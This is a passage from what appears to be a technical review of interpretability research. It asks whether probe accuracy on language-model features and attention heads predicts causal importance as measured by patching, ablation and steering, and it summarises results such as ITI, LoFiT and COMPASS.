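They split the activation $h$ into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features from a large set. Each of the 16,384 features has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ that depends on the input. They then ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction $w$, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one:

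$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{alignment}_i = |\langle w, d_i\rangle|, \qquad \text{sensitivity}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

Here $M$ is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False", and the average is over $N$ statements. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.10. Both lists describe properties of features, so this is not a correlation between probe accuracy and causal effect. The top 16 features on each list had two in common, far more than the 0.02 expected by chance.

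The researchers next removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers for a set of 16 and 27% for a set of 54. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

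A comparison of five sets of 16 features complicates the paper's message:

| How the researchers chose the 16 features | Answers that flip (%) |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, counting feature strength | 17.6 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1 |
| Sensitivity of the answer | 5.4 |
| At random | 0.8 |

Features selected using the model's gradients did no better than features selected using the probe. The most effective set was selected using both the probe and how strongly each feature was active. Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this direction did affect the model's output.

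Both of the weaker lists ignore the feature's activation, $f_i$. A feature can point along the probe's direction, or have a large gradient, and still be almost inactive on the statements in question. Attribution patching avoids this by multiplying the gradient by the actual change in activation. Probe accuracy has a similar weakness when applied to attention heads, because it does not depend on the size of a head's output.

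The researchers also trained logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. All the probes had a training accuracy of at least 98%, but the 30 most heavily weighted features under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with those under no penalty (0.07, where 1 means identical sets). Similarly accurate probes can therefore rely on different features, which is another reason to separate the choice of a site from the choice of a direction.

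### A layer where both measures are high

High probe accuracy and a large causal effect sometimes occur in the same part of a model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models trained on both images and text use image-related representations to solve problems stated only in words.

One experiment on Meta's Chameleon-7B took the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, and removed this direction from the residual stream one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 had the largest effect. Accuracy on following written directions and judging whether they lead back to the start fell by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0%, while accuracy on evaluating logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. In a test on layers 0 to 7, no random direction produced as large a difference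 between the tasks.

The researchers then measured how well a probe could distinguish navigation prompts from logic prompts using only each activation's position along a single direction. They repeated this for two other models that process images and text, BAGEL and Qwen3-VL-8B, using directions built for each model. BAGEL has separate routes for understanding and generating images, and the table covers the understanding route.

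| Model and layer | Probe accuracy along the direction (%) | Compared with random directions | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100 | At most about 1 standard deviation above | Large loss on navigation only |
| BAGEL, layer 27 | 72.9 | 2.65 standard deviations above | No selective loss on spatial tasks |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 54.0 | 1.49 standard deviations below | Large loss on a spatial task |

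Chameleon-7B is the case where probe accuracy and causal effect agree, but the evidence is weak. The two kinds of prompt use such different words that a probe on the full activation separated them perfectly in all 32 layers, and random single directions also did well. The single-direction probe was about as accurate in layers 7 to 15 as at layer 5. Its accuracy differed mainly between the first half of the network and the second, where it fell to an average of 68.3% and a test removal at layer 20 had no effect. This could help narrow the search to the first half, but not identify which layer to choose. In layers 0 to 4, removing the direction caused a drop of at most 6 points.

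Chameleon-7B's accuracy before the intervention was only 42.0%. Guessing would give about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the model was already often failing to give a usable answer. Some of the loss in accuracy may come from more of these failures rather than from worse spatial reasoning.

Qwen3-VL-8B shows the clearest mismatch of the three between decodability and causal effect. Random directions separated the prompts with an average accuracy of 82.5%, while the direction with the large causal effect was close to chance. Removing this direction from layers 0 to 8 lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7%, with no loss on the control task.

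Zhang and colleagues also trained probes within the navigation task, to avoid the difference in vocabulary. Using the full activation, these probes classified whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 82.5% to 90.4% accuracy across ten configurations, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. The highest accuracy was for Emu3, a model that answered only 12% to 18% of the same navigation questions correctly, even though the relevant information could be decoded from its activations.

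### Probe accuracy and behaviour across 32 models

Another way to compare decodability and causal effect is to test whether models with more accurate probes also behave better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues did this for grammar in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, EMNLP 2025). They trained three types of probe to recover the tree of grammatical links between words in a sentence. One, the structural probe, learns a linear map under which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree.

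The behavioural test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, after adjustment for sample size, and the relationship was not statistically significant ($p = 0.117$). The other two probes did no better.

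Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to showed significant relationships. These may be a coincidence, because a control probe that had learned similarities in word meaning rather than grammar correlated strongly with performance on another phenomenon, irregular word forms.

With 32 models, the reported figures correspond to an overall correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. Probes could therefore be useless predictors or moderately good ones, so the result does not establish that there is no relationship.

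Comparing individual sentences is more informative. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that should decide the answer, such as the link between subject and verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time. None of these tests included an intervention, so they show how well decodable grammar predicts success, not whether the models use that grammar.

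### What is known about individual heads

A limited literature search found no study that correlates probe accuracy with patching effect head by head. Researchers have mostly used steering to compare the two ways of choosing heads. Dutta and colleagues, for example, found that editing the heads from which probes best decoded correctness could make a model less accurate.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures decodability and causal effect in the same heads, but one after the other. It selects candidates by ablation and patching, then fits a linear probe to each and discards heads that also respond to text containing only networking vocabulary. Because only heads that passed the causal tests were probed, this procedure can't show how the two measures relate across a whole model.

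The closest evidence comes from Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, who scored every head in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns made of words or symbols, such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. Each head received three scores:

- The **patching score** is the average indirect effect that Todd and colleagues introduced. For most models, the researchers estimated it with attribution patching, which agreed closely with real patching in a check on Llama-3.1-70B.
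- The **concept score** is high if a head's outputs are similar for prompts with the same abstract pattern and different for prompts with different patterns, whatever the language or answer format.
- The **brain score** is high if the patterns that produce similar outputs at a head also produce similar electrical activity in the brains of people doing the task.

The concept score is not probe accuracy, but it also measures how distinctly a head represents something without testing whether the model uses it. It is a stricter measure, because a probe could succeed on outputs that vary a great deal between languages. Pinier and colleagues zeroed heads in the order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from zeroing the same number of random heads:

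| Order of removal | Largest extra loss compared with random heads (points) | Share of heads removed at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 | 12.5 |
| Concept score | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Brain score | 12.8 | 24.5 |

Removing the heads with the highest concept scores did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. Ranking heads only by what they represent can therefore find causally important ones more often than chance, although it did about half as well as patching here. The test somewhat favours patching, because the patching score and the final measurement are both based on correct answers to the same task. The random heads could come from any layer, so some of the concept score's success may come from identifying useful layers. In Llama-3.1-70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores were all in layers 22 to 39 of the model's 80.

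In another experiment on that model, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated elements lowered the model's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads with 100% accuracy.

Pinier and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between brain score and patching score across all the heads in each model. The average was 0.017, and no model exceeded 0.077. Even so, removing heads by brain score did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. A ranking can therefore be somewhat better than chance even when the correlation across all heads is near zero.

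When only a few heads matter, probe accuracy can identify them even if it correlates weakly with causal importance across all heads. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, ablating seven of the 832 heads in one model's language decoder removed more than 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose that only 10 of 1,000 heads matter and that these 10 have the highest probe accuracies, but that accuracy and importance are unrelated among the other 990. Choosing the 10 heads with the highest accuracy would then work perfectly, but the rank correlation across all 1,000 would be only about 0.03. Studies of heads should therefore also report how many of the most important heads rank near the top in accuracy.

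Several causes of disagreement between probe accuracy and causal effect at layers and positions can also apply to heads. Other heads may carry the same information, later layers may override what a head writes, or a head may act too late for its output to reach the answer. The rate of disagreement is harder to generalize to heads. The residual stream holds what all earlier layers have written, so probes on it often reach 100% accuracy, which leaves no differences to rank. A single head's output is much smaller, and probe accuracy varied widely between the heads of LLaMA-7B. This variation makes it easier to rank heads by accuracy, but it doesn't show that the ranking matches causal importance.

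Campbell and colleagues both probed and patched the heads of LLaMA-2-70b-chat, so much of the data for a direct test already exists. A first comparison would only require looking up the probe accuracies of the 46 heads they identified by patching and those of the other heads in the same five layers.

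## Where patching and ablation give wrong rankings

The probe accuracies of the 46 heads that Campbell and colleagues identified would be a fair test of probing only if patching had found the right heads. Causal tests also make mistakes. If one misses an important head, high probe accuracy on that head will wrongly look like a false positive.

### Two heads that do the same job

One source of such mistakes is redundancy. Suppose that heads A, B and C each output 1 when the right answer is "Paris" and 0 otherwise, and that the model's preference for Paris is

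$$F = 4\max(a, b) + 0.5\,c$$

On a Paris prompt, $F$ is 4.5. Zeroing head A leaves $F$ at 4.5 because head B still outputs 1. Zeroing B alone doesn't change $F$ either, but zeroing both cuts it to 0.5. Single-head ablation therefore gives A and B a score of zero and ranks C first, with an effect of 0.5. Probes on A and B would be perfectly accurate, but a researcher who judged them against this ranking would count both heads as false positives.

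In this example, A and B are parallel copies, both active on every Paris prompt. B could instead be a backup in a later layer that outputs 1 only if the prompt calls for Paris and A's output is missing. Zeroing one head at a time gives the same result in both cases, but other tests can distinguish them. The table shows how much each test changes $F$.

| Test | A, with a copy | B, as a copy | A, with a backup | B, as a backup |
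|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the head and freeze later heads | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Restore the head's clean output in a corrupted run | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Xiao and colleagues' path patching freezes later heads at their normal values, which reveals the effect of a head with a backup but not that of a head with a parallel copy that is already active. Restoring clean outputs reveals both copies. The backup head scores zero on all three tests, which is arguably correct because the model doesn't use it on normal prompts.

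### Redundancy in trained models

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze later heads in this way. They wanted to replace ordinary attention in most of the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B with linear attention, which needs less compute on long texts because it compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary. To find the heads that should keep ordinary attention, they hid an item such as a number in a long text, asked the model to retrieve it, and patched in each head's output from a version of the text with a different item. They then used path patching to assign importance to earlier heads that feed into the important ones.

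Only 29 heads had an effect of at least 1% of the gap between the two versions, and 407 had an effect below 0.5%. The top-ranked heads clearly matter, since knocking out roughly the top 1% together made retrieval accuracy collapse, while knocking out random heads did far less damage.

It is less certain that low-ranked heads don't matter than that high-ranked heads do. Tan and colleagues trained hybrid models that kept ordinary attention in different numbers of heads. With 112 heads kept, the model retrieved the right item from among several in 38.4% of tests on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. With about 45 kept, it did so in only 18.7%, even though just 29 heads had passed the importance threshold.

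The researchers suggest that their scores may be incomplete or noisy, or that their training can't preserve the model's abilities under such heavy compression. Redundancy could make the scores incomplete, because a model that can do without any one of these heads may not be able to do without hundreds of them at once. But the team replaced and retrained the heads instead of removing them from the original model, so the result doesn't show whether redundancy is the cause. They advise relying on the set of top heads more than on exact ranks, since patching and ablation underestimate a head's importance when other heads can compensate for it.

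Another comparison suggests that much of the ranking's value comes from choosing which layers to keep heads in. On an easier test with a single item, keeping the 112 most important heads gave 98.7% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for 112 random heads. When every layer had to keep four of its 16 heads, the gap shrank, with 91.1% accuracy for heads chosen by importance and 87.1% for heads chosen at random. On texts of 64,000 tokens or more, choosing within layers by importance did no better than choosing at random (65.2% and 65.3%).

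Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, compared patching with a score based on direct logit attribution. They studied questions whose answers the model must infer from a statement in a long text. For instance, a head may attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" while adding a vector that favours the answer "Yuki". Their method, LOCOS, scores head $h$ by how much it favours the correct token $y$ using the statement rather than the rest of the text:

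$$S_h = \sum_{j \in \text{statement}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{statement}} \phi_j, \qquad \phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^{\top} W_O^{h} v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the vector it reads there, and $u_y$ is the row of the final matrix that gives the logit of $y$. The text has $N$ tokens, of which $n$ are in the statement. The final score averages $S_h$ over the answer tokens.

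The researchers then disabled the top heads together by replacing each head's query with its average. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.401 to 0.321 with five heads disabled and to 0.000 with 50. When they disabled random heads instead, the overlap stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the top heads left recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic near their normal levels, so it did not simply impair the model in general.

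The top ten heads from single-head patching and from LOCOS had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The two methods still agree to some extent, since chance would give an overlap of about 0.1 heads among the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also ranked several first-layer heads highly, while patching did not.

Gema and colleagues give two possible explanations for these first-layer heads. Parallel paths may compensate when an experimenter changes only one head, or later layers may cancel contributions that LOCOS counts. Disabling 50 heads together can't show which explanation is right, because the collapse might come mainly from heads that patching also finds. A better test would be to disable only the heads that LOCOS ranks highly and patching misses, all together.

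Single-head tests can also be more misleading on some tasks than on others. Quirke ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of the five heads selected for a task. Ablating one head caused most of the damage to arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but questions about digits in a Llama model depended on the five heads together.

### An audit of head ablation

Huang audited the basic procedure of zeroing a head and measuring the damage, and found three problems besides redundancy that can make its results misleading.

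The simplest cause of a wrong ranking is the coding error described earlier, zeroing a slice after the output projection, which gave effects almost unrelated to the correct ones. The faulty version still changes the model's predictions and produces a plausible ranking, so an experimenter could easily miss the mistake. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the faulty and correct effects also had a correlation of only 0.001, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Huang recommends automated checks that the code zeroes one head's numbers before the projection and leaves the others unchanged.

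The choice of output measure can also hide effects. GPT-2 small continued 99.5% of the repeated word sequences correctly but solved none of the 200 addition problems, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy on addition. On the word sequences, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. If the right word's probability dropped from 0.90 to 0.55, accuracy would stay the same while the log-probability fell by 0.49. Huang therefore ranked heads by log-probability, which can change in both cases.

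Third, damage to a task does not show that a head is specific to it. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 sequences and tested them on 100 others. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets correlated at 0.974. The five heads had an average effect of 0.412, far above the averages for random heads from any layer and for random heads from the same layers (0.051). None of the 1,000 control sets of either kind matched the five heads.

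But zeroing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to the addition problems. The drop was 0.139 smaller than on the copying task, or about 0.27. Around 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the tasks ($p = 0.078$). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.274. The heads matter for copying, but they may matter for many other tasks too. In DistilGPT2 the difference between tasks was clear ($p = 0.001$), so this lack of specificity may not hold in every model.

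Three of the five heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last, which is another reason for caution. In the standard account of this kind of copying, a later head finds the next word using information that an earlier head has written. The three first-layer heads have no earlier head to read from, so at most they prepare information for the copying. If several later heads can do the copying, redundancy may have kept them out of the top five, although Huang did not test this.

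### What "matters" means

Huang used only zero ablation, and replacing the heads' outputs with something other than zero could have produced a different ranking. Suppose a head adds 3 to $F$ on every prompt about a city, plus 1 if the city is in France and minus 1 if it is in Italy. On a French prompt the head contributes 4, so zeroing it lowers $F$ by 4. Replacing its output with the average over equal numbers of French and Italian prompts lowers $F$ by 1, and patching in its output from an Italian prompt lowers $F$ by 2. Patching in its output from another French prompt doesn't change $F$. All four results are correct, but only the zeroing result includes the 3 that the head adds on every city prompt.

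The choice of contrast pair matters just as much. Three of the studies discussed here look for heads that retrieve information from the prompt, but their patching experiments change different things:

| Study | What the contrasting prompt changes | Heads that patching can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The stored item becomes another of the same type and length | Those whose output depends on which item is stored |
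| Gema and colleagues | The relevant statement is missing or scrambled | Those whose output depends on the statement being there |
| *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* | The record is the same but the question asks for its category | Those whose output depends on the question |

A head that marks the stored item's location but doesn't carry its content could score highly in Gema and colleagues' test and near zero in Tan and colleagues' test. Before using any of these rankings to judge a truthfulness probe, a researcher would need a contrast that changes truthfulness and as little else as possible.

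The heads a model needs can depend on how it produces its answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads in Gemma-4-26B, which processes images and text, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads zeroed, accuracy was 100% when the model reasoned in words before answering. An experimenter could therefore judge these heads essential or irrelevant, depending on whether the model reasoned before the scored answer.

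Removing a head and restoring it can also lead to opposite conclusions about its importance. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a 16-head transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Six heads made up its main circuit, but for four of them, restoring only that head's clean output in a corrupted run made the prediction worse. These outputs apparently help only when combined with a signal from an earlier head.

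### Searching for sets of heads

Testing heads in groups can account for redundancy, but Qwen3-8B has 662,976 possible pairs of heads. Quirke zeroed 256 random groups of 32 heads and used regression to estimate each head's share of the damage. This method identified the main arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but missed some heads in the sets that direct ablation had selected.

Greedy search builds a group one head at a time. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* applies it to prompts that contain a website's address record and ask for one of its fields. If $\mathcal L(S)$ is the drop in the right answer's log-probability after zeroing the set $S$, each step adds the head

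$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\,\big[\mathcal L(S \cup \{h\}) - \mathcal L(S)\big]$$

The search stops after ten heads, or when the next head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect. It measures each head's effect with the previously chosen heads removed, so it can identify a head that seemed unimportant alone. But it covers only the 30 heads with the largest single-head effects, so it may exclude a fully redundant head.

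Even without that limit, greedy removal would fail on the example with heads A, B and C. It would remove C first and then stop, because removing either A or B adds nothing. A search that starts from a corrupted run and restores heads would find A at once, since restoring it raises $F$ by 4. But it could miss heads that work only in combination, like those in the particle classifier.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore score sets on removal and recovery together. They gave Pythia-410M, a model with 384 heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measured $\Delta$, the change in the model's preference between two answer words when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither word was correct, so $\Delta$ shows only how the model responds to the counts. For a set of heads $S$,

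$$\text{removal}(S) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery}(S) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is what remains of $\Delta$ after zeroing the set. $\Gamma$ is the change produced by patching in the heads' average outputs from the other count. The researchers patched in both directions and averaged the two recovery scores. If $\Delta$ is 2, ablation leaves 0.5 and patching produces a change of 2.4, then removal is 0.75 and recovery is 0.8, because the formula penalises overshooting. Their greedy search adds whichever head most improves the average of removal and recovery, up to 12 heads.

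They compared the result with the same number of heads ranked by patching each one separately, in one direction:

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Sum | Sum for heads ranked singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

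Single-head patching achieved 90% to 99% of the joint search's score, even though the joint search optimised that score directly. Random sets of heads from the same layers had removal scores of only 0.02 to 0.07. Ranking heads separately was therefore somewhat worse than searching jointly on this task, but still useful.

The heads selected by joint search still depend on the output measure. When Li, Khargonekar and Shen changed the answer words to "cat" and "dog", the heads chosen for the original words removed 38% of the effect on average, while newly chosen heads removed 64%. The selected heads did have some influence in a separate test with ordinary language, where the model read 16 reports and judged which of two states more of them supported. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random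 heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the language task itself.

Ablating heads as a group can also hide individual effects that cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads that respond to a demonstrated task into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. A group containing both kinds might have little effect when ablated, even if each head had a large effect alone. The paper therefore assigns each head a role before ablating heads separately and together on new prompts.

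### Causal tests first, then probes

Some researchers now use causal tests to find heads and probes to study what information those heads carry, instead of treating the two methods as rival ways to choose heads. Similarly, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patches head outputs in GPT-2 small to decide where to look for interpretable features.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* first zeroes each head in five models, then patches the 50 with the largest effects. One patch tests necessity by inserting the head's output from a question about the record's category into a retrieval prompt. The reverse patch tests sufficiency. The researchers keep up to 20 heads with the highest combined scores, if ablating them hurts retrieval more than it hurts three control tasks on average. The vocabulary screen described earlier then leaves one to nine heads per model.

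A classifier trained on these heads detected retrieval prompts with 99.5% to 100% accuracy on held-out data. The team also ranked the individual numbers in each head's output, both by the damage from zeroing them and by how much information they carried about the type of prompt. The two rankings agreed on the most important number in only one of the five models. In another model, a detector using only the number with the largest causal effect had an AUC of 0.665, compared with 1.000 for a detector using the full head. Even within a head that scores highly on both decodability and causal effect, the two measures can therefore rank individual numbers differently.

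Quirke screened heads by ablation, examined what the selected heads encode, and then tested them by restoring their outputs or moving them to other prompts. In the screen, a head's score is the damage that ablating it does to one type of task minus the largest damage it does to any other. The screen found a clearly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. Probes on the combined outputs of the selected heads identified the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke also broke the outputs into their main directions of variation, and some of the strongest reflected the surface form of the prompt.

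None of the selected heads that Quirke tested could cleanly transfer a computation to another prompt. This doesn't prove that the heads carry no instruction to perform the computation, because the method can miss one. A known function vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite.

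Both pipelines begin with single-head ablation, so they may never probe a head if another head can compensate for its removal. Researchers could reduce this risk by also probing every head at the start, then ablating together the heads that have high probe accuracy but little effect when ablated alone.

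## Which selection rule finds better heads for steering

Patching and ablation can both misrank heads, so someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may prefer to test steering directly. They can choose one set of heads by probe accuracy and another by estimated effect on the output, steer each set, and compare the results. For a fair comparison, both sets should have the same number of heads, come from similar layers and receive the same kind of edit, at a strength that suits each set. Published comparisons meet some of these conditions but rarely all of them.

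### Training the same kind of edit on different heads

In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) compared several ways of choosing heads while keeping the number of heads and the type of edit the same. They trained their steering vectors instead of calculating them from average activations. They froze the model's weights, added an offset to the output of each chosen head, and used gradient descent to find the offsets that most improved the model's answers on 500 or fewer training examples.

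Their own selection rule, LoFiT, also relies on training. It first rescales every head's output, number by number:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; (1 + A) \odot a$$

where $A$ is a list of adjustable factors and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The factors start near zero and training penalises large ones, so $A$ grows only at heads where rescaling improves the model's answers. LoFiT keeps the heads with the largest $\lVert A \rVert$, discards the factors and trains offsets at those heads. Like patching, this rule depends on what happens to the model's output. But it measures how useful it is to change a head, not how much the head contributed beforehand.

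The researchers edited about 3% of the heads in each of three models and tested the edited models on TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. They scored TruthfulQA by MC1. In MQuAKE, the model must assume a changed fact is true and answer a question that follows from it. In CLUTRR, it must work out how two family members are related.

| Task | Model | Random heads (%) | Highest probe accuracy (%) | LoFiT (%) |
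|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-7B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| MQuAKE | Gemma-7B | 65.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| MQuAKE | Llama 2 7B | 71.9 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| MQuAKE | Llama 2 13B | 67.1 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| CLUTRR | Gemma-7B | 86.0 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| CLUTRR | Llama 2 7B | 88.0 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| CLUTRR | Llama 2 13B | 90.7 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
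| Average | | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Heads with high probe accuracy beat random heads on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE in all three models, but did worse than random heads on CLUTRR in all three. The largest gains, 10.5 points on TruthfulQA and 7.5 on MQuAKE, are much bigger than the sampling error from the test questions. On CLUTRR, even the largest loss, 3.1 points, could be chance, because with 450 test questions each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The random scores may also depend on which heads were drawn.

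The choice of heads seems to matter little on CLUTRR. Yin and colleagues found that heads chosen for other tasks worked about as well on it as heads chosen for CLUTRR, perhaps because the task is easy to learn. On TruthfulQA, using heads chosen for another task lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2 13B these heads could be worse than random ones.

Two further rules did poorly. Editing the heads in the layer with the most accurate probe averaged 67.2%, below random selection. Training offsets at every head and keeping the heads with the largest offsets averaged 69.9%, only half a point above random. This second rule also uses the model's output, so using the output is not enough to make a rule better than probing.

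The type of vector made a bigger difference than the choice of heads. Averaged over the three models, the TruthfulQA score was 29.7% without steering and 31.9% with ordinary ITI. Trained offsets raised it to 56.8% at the heads with the highest probe accuracy and 52.0% at random heads. Training can find a useful offset even at a head the model was not using for the task, so the choice of heads may matter more for a fixed difference of means, which can't adapt.

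### Scoring the planned edit

Dutta and colleagues kept ITI's fixed vectors and changed the selection rule. Their method, COMPASS, tries to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. They told each model to answer directly, without showing its working, and graded the answers. For each head, they calculated the direction $\theta$ from the average output before incorrect answers to the average before correct ones, measured at the last token of the prompt. They then scored the head by

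$$s = \big\langle W_U^{\top}\Delta p,\;\; W_O\,\sigma\,\theta \big\rangle, \qquad \Delta p = p_{+} - p_{-}$$

The second vector in the angle brackets, $W_O\sigma\theta$, is what the edit adds to the residual stream when the researcher steers the head by one standard deviation. The first vector represents the desired change in the output. For each token, $p_+$ is the share of correct answers that begin with it, and $p_-$ is the share of incorrect answers that do. The entries of $\Delta p$ are therefore positive for tokens that begin a larger share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones. The transpose of $W_U$, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, converts $\Delta p$ into a direction in the residual stream.

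Moving $W_U$ to the other side gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

$$s = \sum_{v} \Delta p_v \,\big(W_U W_O\,\sigma\,\theta\big)_v$$

Each term multiplies the change in one token's logit by how strongly that token is associated with correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "To" begins 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, while "$" begins 10% and 50%. Subtracting gives their entries in $\Delta p$, 0.4 and −0.4. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 0.5 and lowers that of "$" by 0.25, the head's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.25) = 0.3. If steering raises both logits by 0.5, the two terms cancel and the score is zero.

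The score is a form of direct logit attribution, applied to the planned edit instead of the head's normal output. It resembles the approximate patching effect $g^{\top}W_O\Delta$, but it uses the planned edit $\sigma\theta$ in place of the difference in means $\Delta$, and a fixed vector that counts only the direct path to the logits in place of the gradient $g$. Calculating it requires only the model's weights, the stored activations and the first token of each answer, with no patched runs.

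Dutta and colleagues steered the eight highest-scoring heads and compared the results with ITI, which steered the eight heads with the highest probe accuracy:

| Model | Test | No steering (%) | ITI (%) | COMPASS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
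| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

COMPASS did better than ITI in all nine cases, and ITI did worse than no steering in eight of them. Dutta and colleagues take this to confirm that heads chosen by decodability may have no causal effect, or the wrong one.

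However, the comparison changes more than the selection rule. According to the appendix, both methods steer eight heads along the difference of means, although the main text describes ITI as steering along the probe direction. ITI chose its heads from the whole model, while COMPASS chose from a few late layers. The researchers also used 300 development problems to select COMPASS's layers and strength together. Steering an early or middle layer changes everything the later layers compute, so steering by the same number of standard deviations may do far more damage there than in the last layer.

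The ITI strengths ranged from 8 to 32 standard deviations. A strength of zero would give the unsteered model, so a low enough strength would have avoided nearly all of the damage. ITI's large losses therefore show that every strength tried was too high for those heads, but they don't show that the heads were useless for steering.

### A control with random heads from the same layers

A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. Dutta and colleagues compared their eight heads with eight random heads from the same layers, using Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 problems in MATH-500. They kept $\alpha$ the same and steered each head along its own difference of means.

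| Heads steered | Direction | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.8 |
| Eight highest-scoring | Difference of means | 45.0 |
| Eight random, same layers | Difference of means | 41.1 |
| Eight highest-scoring | Random | 39.7 |

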